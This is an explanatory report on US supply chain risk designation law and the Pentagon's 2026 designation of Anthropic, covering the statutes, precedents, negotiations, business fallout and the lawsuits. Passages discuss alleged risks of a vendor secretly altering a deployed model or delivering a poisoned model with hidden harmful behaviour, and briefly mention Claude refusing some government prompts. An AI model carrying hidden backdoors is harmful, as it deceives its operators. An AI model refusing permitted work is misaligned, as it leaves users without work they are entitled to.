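# Government designation of AI developers as national security risks, and the political response

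## How a government can name a company a security risk

A national security designation is a formal government finding that a company or product is a security risk, and it carries legal consequences. Until recently, governments mostly made such findings about foreign suppliers of telecoms equipment and security software. In 2025 and 2026 they began to make them about AI developers. Several governments barred their staff from using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a security risk. The two had disagreed over contract terms that ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

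Those two courts applied different laws. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252") lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("Section 4713"), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets the heads of federal agencies exclude a source from information technology purchases. The differences between the laws mattered a good deal, though the two look similar at first.

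### Dropping, debarring and designating

An agency that simply no longer wants a supplier can pick a competitor at the next award, let the contract run out, or cancel it. The supplier loses that agency's business, but other agencies can still buy its product and other contractors can still build on it. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

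A company that loses a contract award can file a bid protest, a complaint that the agency broke the procurement rules. It can file with the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the audit arm of Congress) or the Court of Federal Claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests*, a protest to the agency or the GAO generally pauses the award while the protest is pending. A suit in the court costs more and does not automatically pause the award, but the court can issue a binding order.

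Debarment is a heavier measure. An agency shuts a contractor out of federal contracts in general, typically for fraud or serious failures on earlier work. The contractor gets notice and a chance to contest the case, with a hearing where the two sides dispute the facts. It can then sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which judges review agency decisions. (The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear such a case, as PubKGroup, a procurement news service, noted in reporting one contractor's failed attempt.)

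A designation is based on risk, so the official does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. The official can also keep part of the reasoning secret. The agency can tell its other contractors to exclude the company from their subcontracts, and Section 3252 gives the company no right to a hearing before it is designated. The Northern District of California suggested that Congress may have left out the usual debarment procedures because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors, who lack due process rights. American companies have those rights, so the lack of these procedures becomes a constitutional problem when an official designates one.

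### What Congress was afraid of

In 2010, Congress worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack, according to a Senate report cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California. A military computer contains parts and code from many companies in many countries. Someone could tamper with any of it between design and delivery, and the buyer might never notice. Congress therefore gave the Secretary of Defense the power to refuse suspect sources when buying certain sensitive systems.

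That first version was section 806 of a defence authorisation act, one of the yearly laws that set military policy. The Pentagon read it narrowly, and its implementing rule in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* limited the power to information technology that is, is part of, or supports a covered system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

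Congress wrote the power into the permanent code in August 2018, and the section was later renumbered. In December 2018 it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which extended the approach well beyond the Pentagon. FASCSA also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. Covington's *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) describes the council's purpose as providing a centralised, deliberative process for deciding whether a supplier endangers national security.

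### The two statutes side by side

Under either section, an official makes a written determination that allows the agency to take a few specific procurement actions. Neither section uses the word "designation" in its operative text. The agency may exclude a source that fails a qualification standard on supply chain risk, or one whose bid gets an unacceptable rating on that risk. It may also refuse to let a contractor subcontract with a particular source, or direct the contractor to exclude that source. Section 4713 also allows the agency to find that a source is not a "responsible" one to contract with.

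The comparison below follows the official U.S. Code text of Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, and Section 4713.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, or the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of an executive agency, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard |
| Purchases within reach | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology and telecoms of nearly every kind, cloud services included |
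| Internal steps | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the procurement or class of procurements that the decision covers |
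| Notice to the company | No requirement | Notice of the recommendation, with 30 days to reply |
| Notice to Congress | The defence committees, and the intelligence committees for intelligence systems | A longer list of committees, and the leaders of both chambers |
| Urgency | No provision | The agency may act first and give notice afterwards |
| Court | None named | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
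| Expiry | None | 31 December 2033 |

The row on purchases understates the largest practical difference. Section 3252 applies to a "covered system", which the statute defines as a national security system under federal information security law. The Northern District of California gave as examples systems for intelligence activities, for the command and control of military forces, or for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The power also covers components that the Pentagon buys for such a system, if tampering with them could endanger the whole system, but not equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. A company that builds missile guidance software and separately uses a chatbot to write its job advertisements could apparently keep the chatbot. On the court's reading, the Secretary also cannot use Section 3252 to bar a supplier from other government agencies, or to order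 every defence contractor to stop dealing with it.

Section 4713 applies to a "covered article", which is a far broader category. It includes cloud computing "of all types", telecoms equipment and services, the processing of certain sensitive but unclassified information, and any hardware, software or service with embedded or incidental information technology. An AI model that an agency uses for routine office work could be covered.

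Congress required more procedure in exchange for the wider reach. Ordinarily, the two senior officers review any available risk assessment and jointly recommend action against a "significant supply chain risk". The agency then tells the company in confidence that it is considering an exclusion, and discloses the basis as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The company has 30 days to respond with information and argument. The agency head must consider the response and consult the chief information security officer before making the determination, and must notify Congress before excluding any company. The agency head must also review every determination still in force once a year.

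An agency head who finds that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action may delay the notice and make the determination without hearing from the company. The agency must then use the power within 60 days. Afterwards, it must notify the company, promptly consider the response, and change the decision if the response warrants it. By the time the company can respond, the exclusion may already be hurting it. The agency must also notify Congress of the procurement actions within seven days.

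Both laws use the test of "less intrusive measures", but neither defines the phrase. Such measures could plausibly include extra testing, a rewritten contract, keeping the product off the most sensitive networks, or letting the contract lapse. The official cannot just assert that the test is met, because the notice to Congress must discuss which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why they would not be enough. Neither law specifies how closely a court should review that discussion.

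Section 3252 resembled Section 4713 more closely until Congress amended it in December 2024. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense previously needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The acquisition chief also had to agree to the determination. Congress replaced these requirements with a duty to consult, which made the statute easier to satisfy. By early 2026, however, the Pentagon had not fully updated its regulations, which still required the intelligence chief's risk assessment, as the federal district court for the Northern District of California pointed out.

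### "An adversary" or "any person"

The definitions of supply chain risk differ by a few words. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered article at some point in its life. The person's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the article works or the information on it.

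"Any person" plainly includes an American company, but "an adversary" might not, and Congress did not define the word in Section 3252. A foreign intelligence service clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a domestic supplier that argues with the Pentagon over contract terms ever could. The closing verbs also differ. "Subvert" suggests working against a system's owner, while "manipulate" does not necessarily imply ill will.

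Section 4713 does not make clear whether "manipulate" requires hostile intent. The word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which could mean that the whole list concerns hostile acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which could mean that the others need no malice. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, the judges who heard Anthropic's appeal split on this point, with the majority requiring no bad motive and the dissenter requiring one.

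Under Section 4713, an agency may not exclude an otherwise qualified source solely because it is foreign-owned.

### Where a designated company can sue

Section 3252 does not specify a court where a company can challenge its exclusion. If the Secretary chooses to withhold the reasons for an exclusion, the action cannot be reviewed "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court", though the scope of that phrase is open to dispute. Otherwise, a company can sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as a debarred contractor would, and add any constitutional claims it has.

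Congress allows a company to challenge an exclusion under Section 4713 only in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), not through a bid protest or in any other forum. The company must file within 60 days of the notice. Only the Supreme Court can review the D.C. Circuit's decision. The D.C. Circuit must strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the statute, lacks substantial support in the record or skips a required procedure.

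The standard of review is close to the ordinary one for agency decisions, but the government gives the court everything the official relied on and gives the company only the parts that are neither classified nor privileged. Judges may base their decision on classified material that the company never sees, even after it loses.

An agency that invokes both laws may therefore have to defend one decision in two courts. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit and a complaint in the Northern District of California, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), published the same day. A win against one designation does not remove the other, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that it was fighting two designations made under separate authorities.

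### Kaspersky, Huawei and Acronis

The best-known exclusions before 2026 used neither section. Kaspersky Lab is a Russia-based maker of antivirus software, which needs deep access to the machines it protects. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security used a federal information security statute to order civilian agencies to identify Kaspersky products on their systems, plan to stop using them, and begin removing them after 90 days. The notice also gave affected companies a way to respond and request a review, so Kaspersky could contest the order before removal began (Department of Homeland Security, 2017).

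According to the District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018), the concerns included the company's exposure to "non-legal forms of pressure" from the Russian government, which might pressure Kaspersky regardless of what the company wanted. Congress soon followed the department's order with a broader ban in the defence authorisation act for 2018.

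Kaspersky Lab sued over both measures. In its complaint against the statute, the company said that no court had found against it, and that homeland security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that it had helped anyone breach a government system. It called the ban a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit (2018) upheld the dismissal of both suits. The judges took the facts in the complaint as true, as courts do at that early stage, so they did not have to decide whether Kaspersky had done anything wrong, and the government did not have to prove that it had. The restrictions later grew, and Kaspersky may no longer sell antivirus or cybersecurity products in the United States, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01* page.

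Congress also named Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The section barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE, and from contracting with companies that relied on that equipment. The same act put the present Section 3252 into the code. Huawei challenged Section 889 as a bill of attainder in a federal court in Texas and lost in February 2020. The Federal Communications Commission separately designated Huawei a threat to communications networks that year, which stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on its equipment. A federal appeals court upheld the rule behind that designation in 2021.

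The concern with both companies was that a foreign government might work through a supplier from its own country. Congress itself had named each company, which gave the bans a firmer legal basis than one official's determination would have and left the companies with mostly constitutional arguments against them.

FASCSA offers a second route besides Section 4713, though it was not publicly used until September 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends an order, and the decision falls to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, or the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The target gets notice and 30 days to respond, much as under Section 4713, and the U.S. Code again rules out action based solely on foreign ownership. An exclusion order stops future purchases, while a removal order requires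 agencies to remove what they already have. If all three officials issue orders, the exclusion can cover the whole government.

The first target was Acronis AG, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a briefing by the law firm PilieroMazza. The Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis and its affiliates from intelligence agency purchases and ordered their products removed from intelligence systems. Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the entry in the government's contracting database. The entry lists an active date of 11 July 2025, a creation date of 15 September and an "indefinite" end. To explain the decision, it refers only to information already relayed to Acronis. The public was given no reasons, as the National Law Review observed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence was strong.

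Within days of the order, the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share, told the companies on those contracts that it would apply the order too. Inside Government Contracts noted that the rule does not explicitly stop other agencies from adopting an order this way. Contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clause must check the database at least every three months and look into their own supply chains. If they find a banned product, they have three business days to report it, according to Crowell & Moring.

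Acronis is a weak precedent for what followed because it was a foreign company, the government gave its reasons in private, and the order came through the council's process rather than from one agency head. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, still called the 2018 act "rarely used" when Anthropic's case reached oral argument in May 2026. It is harder to tell how often Section 3252 has been used, since the Secretary may withhold the basis for an exclusion and the public may not know of every use.

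### Other instruments

Procurement law governs only what the government and its contractors buy, but the government can also restrict what a company sends abroad through export licensing. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone ships controlled goods, software or technology, and it can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. It can also treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

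The US government also keeps lists of foreign companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, and the Pentagon uses its Section 1260H list to name what it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Many governments have also banned particular apps or models from official phones and computers, though the public can still use them.

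The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that national defence needs, so the government can use it to compel a firm to supply instead of shutting the firm out. According to undisputed evidence in the Northern District of California, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that he would designate it a supply chain risk if it did not drop its restrictions within three days. Alternatively, he warned, the Pentagon might invoke the Act, declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

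## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in early 2026

### Claude's place in the military before the dispute

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's models for about two years when it designated the company in March 2026. The military first used Claude in 2024, according to a D.C. Circuit order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's hurdles for classified work, Scientific American reported, and for some time afterwards Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified systems. In its complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic described Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, a term for the most capable AI models.

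Military staff mostly reached Claude through other companies' platforms. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that handle classified material better than the commercial version, which may refuse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed the uses as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A source told Scientific American that Claude had no connection to systems that could set off a weapon. It turned large amounts of raw information into readable summaries.

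The government vetted Anthropic thoroughly before the designation, in steps that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its August 2026 judgment. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's limits on military use were in force throughout, and the Pentagon's file contains no supply chain complaint about Anthropic from those years.

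Government lawyers later cited one bad experience from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the file suggests that the agency suspected malice.

### The "all lawful uses" clause

Anthropic requires every customer to accept a usage policy, which lists things they may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

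In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), this was when the Pentagon first insisted on a clause allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

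Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle and argued that a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a capable AI system could automatically combine them into a full picture of every American's life. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon in private that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended.

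Amodei objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought the models made too many mistakes and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

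The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. It did not single out Anthropic at first. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

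There is a practical argument for this as well as a constitutional one. Military planners need to know in advance what they can use a tool for, and people can disagree about when a weapon counts as autonomous or when surveillance becomes "mass". Thayer (2026) made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic replied that its two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations, and that as far as Amodei knew they had never interfered with one. A commander's lawyers would still have had to interpret them.

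Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. They traded draft contract language, and the tone stayed polite. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

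The two sides were less polite in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Newspapers reported both sides' positions from unnamed sources, and Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the coverage.

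### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to attack. But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause or face designation or the Defense Production Act.

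Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats are less contradictory than he suggested, because an official could believe that the military depends on Claude and therefore worry that Anthropic might withdraw it. However, that worry is about losing access, while Section 3252 and Section 4713 are about tampering, and it would be odd to force a company suspected of tampering to keep supplying the military.

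In the same statement, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors. He promised a smooth handover if it dropped Anthropic, with Claude available for as long as the military needed it.

### Two posts and two formal designations

President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

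A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. He also ordered that, with immediate effect, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final.

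That last order was very broad. Read literally, the post required a firm that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer customer emails to give up either Claude or its Army business. The order would also have applied to Anthropic's own suppliers and investors. Amazon and Google each own a tenth or more of Anthropic, according to the disclosure in Anthropic's brief, and both sell cloud computing to the Pentagon.

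The formal designations were narrower and did not require military suppliers to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as email. Anthropic received them on 4 March in two letters, one under each statute, which Hegseth had signed and dated the day before. The Section 3252 letter barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The Section 4713 letter covered all of Anthropic's eligible products and services and invoked every procurement action the law allows.

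Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the designation applied only where Claude was a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the vast majority would notice no change. But Hegseth had neither deleted nor withdrawn his post. On 24 March a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said in court that the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic's lawyer called this a significant concession but said it came 25 days late, and that many people who read the post may have taken it for a legal order. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings.

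Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He wrote, "I think we are very close here", and added that he was running out of time. Hegseth had already signed the designations, and Anthropic received them later that day.

### Emil Michael's memorandum

The Pentagon explained the designation in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who assessed the risk Anthropic posed while he was negotiating with the company. The government dates the memorandum to 2 March, the first working day after the posts. On 3 March two senior officials recommended the designation based on Michael's analysis, and Hegseth approved it. Anthropic did not see the memorandum until 19 March, ten days after it sued, and described its copy as undated. Unless another source is cited, the quotations below come from the judgment of the Northern District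 of California.

Michael first wrote that by insisting on contract terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and argued that this alone met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. He then described the risk as growing during the talks, from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat", and gave five main reasons.

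The most serious concern was that Anthropic might secretly change Claude. Michael wrote that the company could "disable its technology", or alter the model's behaviour before or during a military operation, if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

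Anthropic answered with court declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government did not contest their account of the technology. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test it, using prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing the answers with earlier results and with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The model goes into service only after approval, and from then on Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. To change anything, the company would have to train a new model and submit it to the same tests, and the Pentagon would decide whether to install it.

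This also means Anthropic cannot enforce its usage policy on military systems. If the Pentagon broke the two restrictions, the company would have no direct way of knowing.

Michael's account changed during the case. In a 17 March declaration, he still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that its true concern was "model poisoning" rather than real-time access. It said Anthropic might deliver a new version of Claude with hidden harmful behaviour.

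Testing might miss a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances, because testers can only find the behaviour they think to look for. But this is true of any company's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. That left a judgment about whether Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to supply such a model. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it has not claimed that the audit found any.

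Michael's second reason was "drift", the possibility that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. On the uncontested facts, a deployed Claude model does not change after delivery, so a model already in service cannot degrade in this way. A new version could be worse than the old one, but the Pentagon could find that out before switching.

Third, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic has denied ever asking for an approval role. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. Anthropic could have seen an exception by telephone as an offer to be more flexible than the written contract, but to an officer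 facing an incoming missile, having to call a software company for permission would look very much like a veto. The Pentagon's file contains no evidence of any other such demand, so the claim depends on how one interprets that meeting.

The fourth reason was Anthropic's behaviour in public. Michael accused the company of using the Pentagon's good-faith negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations" and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers later argued that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. As risk analysis, this is the weakest part of the memorandum, because Anthropic had announced its objections and offered to help its replacement settle in, which gave little sign that it would resort to secret sabotage. Pentagon officials had also argued their case in public. Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a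 "God-complex" on X, The Information reported.

Finally, Michael wrote that during active military operations Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" for a purpose that its contract clearly allowed. He explained in his 17 March declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the military with operational support software. Michael did not say that Anthropic took any step to stop the use, though an attempt to interfere with an operation would have been the strongest evidence in the memorandum. The file also does not show whether the executive was asking about the operation's ethics, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

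Michael did not discuss what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, although both statutes require a finding on that point. The government's lawyers later raised a concern he had not mentioned. If the Pentagon only dropped Anthropic as a direct supplier, Claude could still enter military systems through a subcontractor. The concern is sensible because much of the Pentagon's access to Claude came through other companies.

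### What the designation did to Anthropic's business

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours. On 27 February the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic products. A State Department official told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

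The next week, the Treasury dropped Claude, the Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks against it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance". Michael's scenario of a model failing in combat did not apply to most of these agencies, and some had acted before he wrote his memorandum.

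Private companies had a harder decision because they had to work out which orders were real. Law firms warned clients that the measures might apply broadly and that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products for the government because they could not tell what to do about work that Claude had helped produce.

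Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. It was seeking an injunction, which gave it a reason to forecast large losses. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and that its valuation had risen. But a judge had already suspended most of the measures on 26 March, so the growth is weak evidence of what the measures would have done if left in place.

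Accounts differ on what happened to Anthropic's existing contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the March notice. But the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction because it had not yet lost its federal contracts.

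### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival and the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon described a "safety layer" that would apply to the military's use of OpenAI's models. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted that language and sought safeguards by other means.

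Amodei criticised the deal in a 1,600-word message to staff that evening. He called the safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "straight up lies". He also wrote that the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. The Information reported on the message on 4 March. The next day Amodei apologised for its tone, said that it did not reflect his considered views, and added that even OpenAI had later described its own announcement as confusing.

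The message is poor evidence about OpenAI's contract, since an angry competitor wrote it within hours of the announcement. The government cited it in court as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, but it is also poor evidence for the designation, because nothing suggests that officials had seen it when Hegseth signed the papers on 3 March.

OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative supplier, which strengthened its bargaining position. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

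### Mythos

Meanwhile, other parts of the government sought more of Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. It also put substantial resources into securing critical software at no charge to national security customers.

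On 17 April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. Anthropic's evidence describes the talks as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

A defender of the designation could argue that looking for software flaws differs from planning a battle, and that people can check a proposed fix before installing it. That distinction would support keeping Claude out of certain systems, but it is a weaker justification for a notice that covered all of Anthropic's eligible products, especially since the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. The government gave the federal court in the Northern District of California no evidence explaining why it would want to work on such projects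 with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also required officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts across the defence industry. It therefore went beyond the national security systems that Section 3252 covers, but was narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

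Anthropic pointed out in its brief that six months was a long time to keep using a product Hegseth considered an urgent danger. The Pentagon had a practical reason for the delay. Scientific American explained that Claude sat on top of other software in tightly controlled parts of classified networks, and technicians had to detach each connection separately. Cutting it off overnight could have disrupted work during what Amodei called "major combat operations". He offered to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, until the move was complete.

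The courts did not stop the removal. The California injunction of 26 March left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A week later, Michael posted on X that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* (Milwaukee Sun). He was responding to confusion within the administration, which *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day before.

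On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and had removed Claude from the Maven Smart System, a military data analysis platform made by the contractor Palantir.

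## The California lawsuit over retaliation

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, five days after it received the designation letters, Anthropic sued in San Francisco. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) listed eighteen federal bodies as defendants, from the Pentagon to the National Endowment for the Arts, but not the President. The company challenged Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the formal designation under Section 3252. It had to challenge the Section 4713 designation separately in the D.C. Circuit.

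Anthropic made five claims. It argued that officials had punished it for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. It also argued that Hegseth had gone beyond what Section 3252 allows and acted arbitrarily, that other agencies had imposed a sanction no law authorised, and that the President had no power to order agencies to drop Anthropic.

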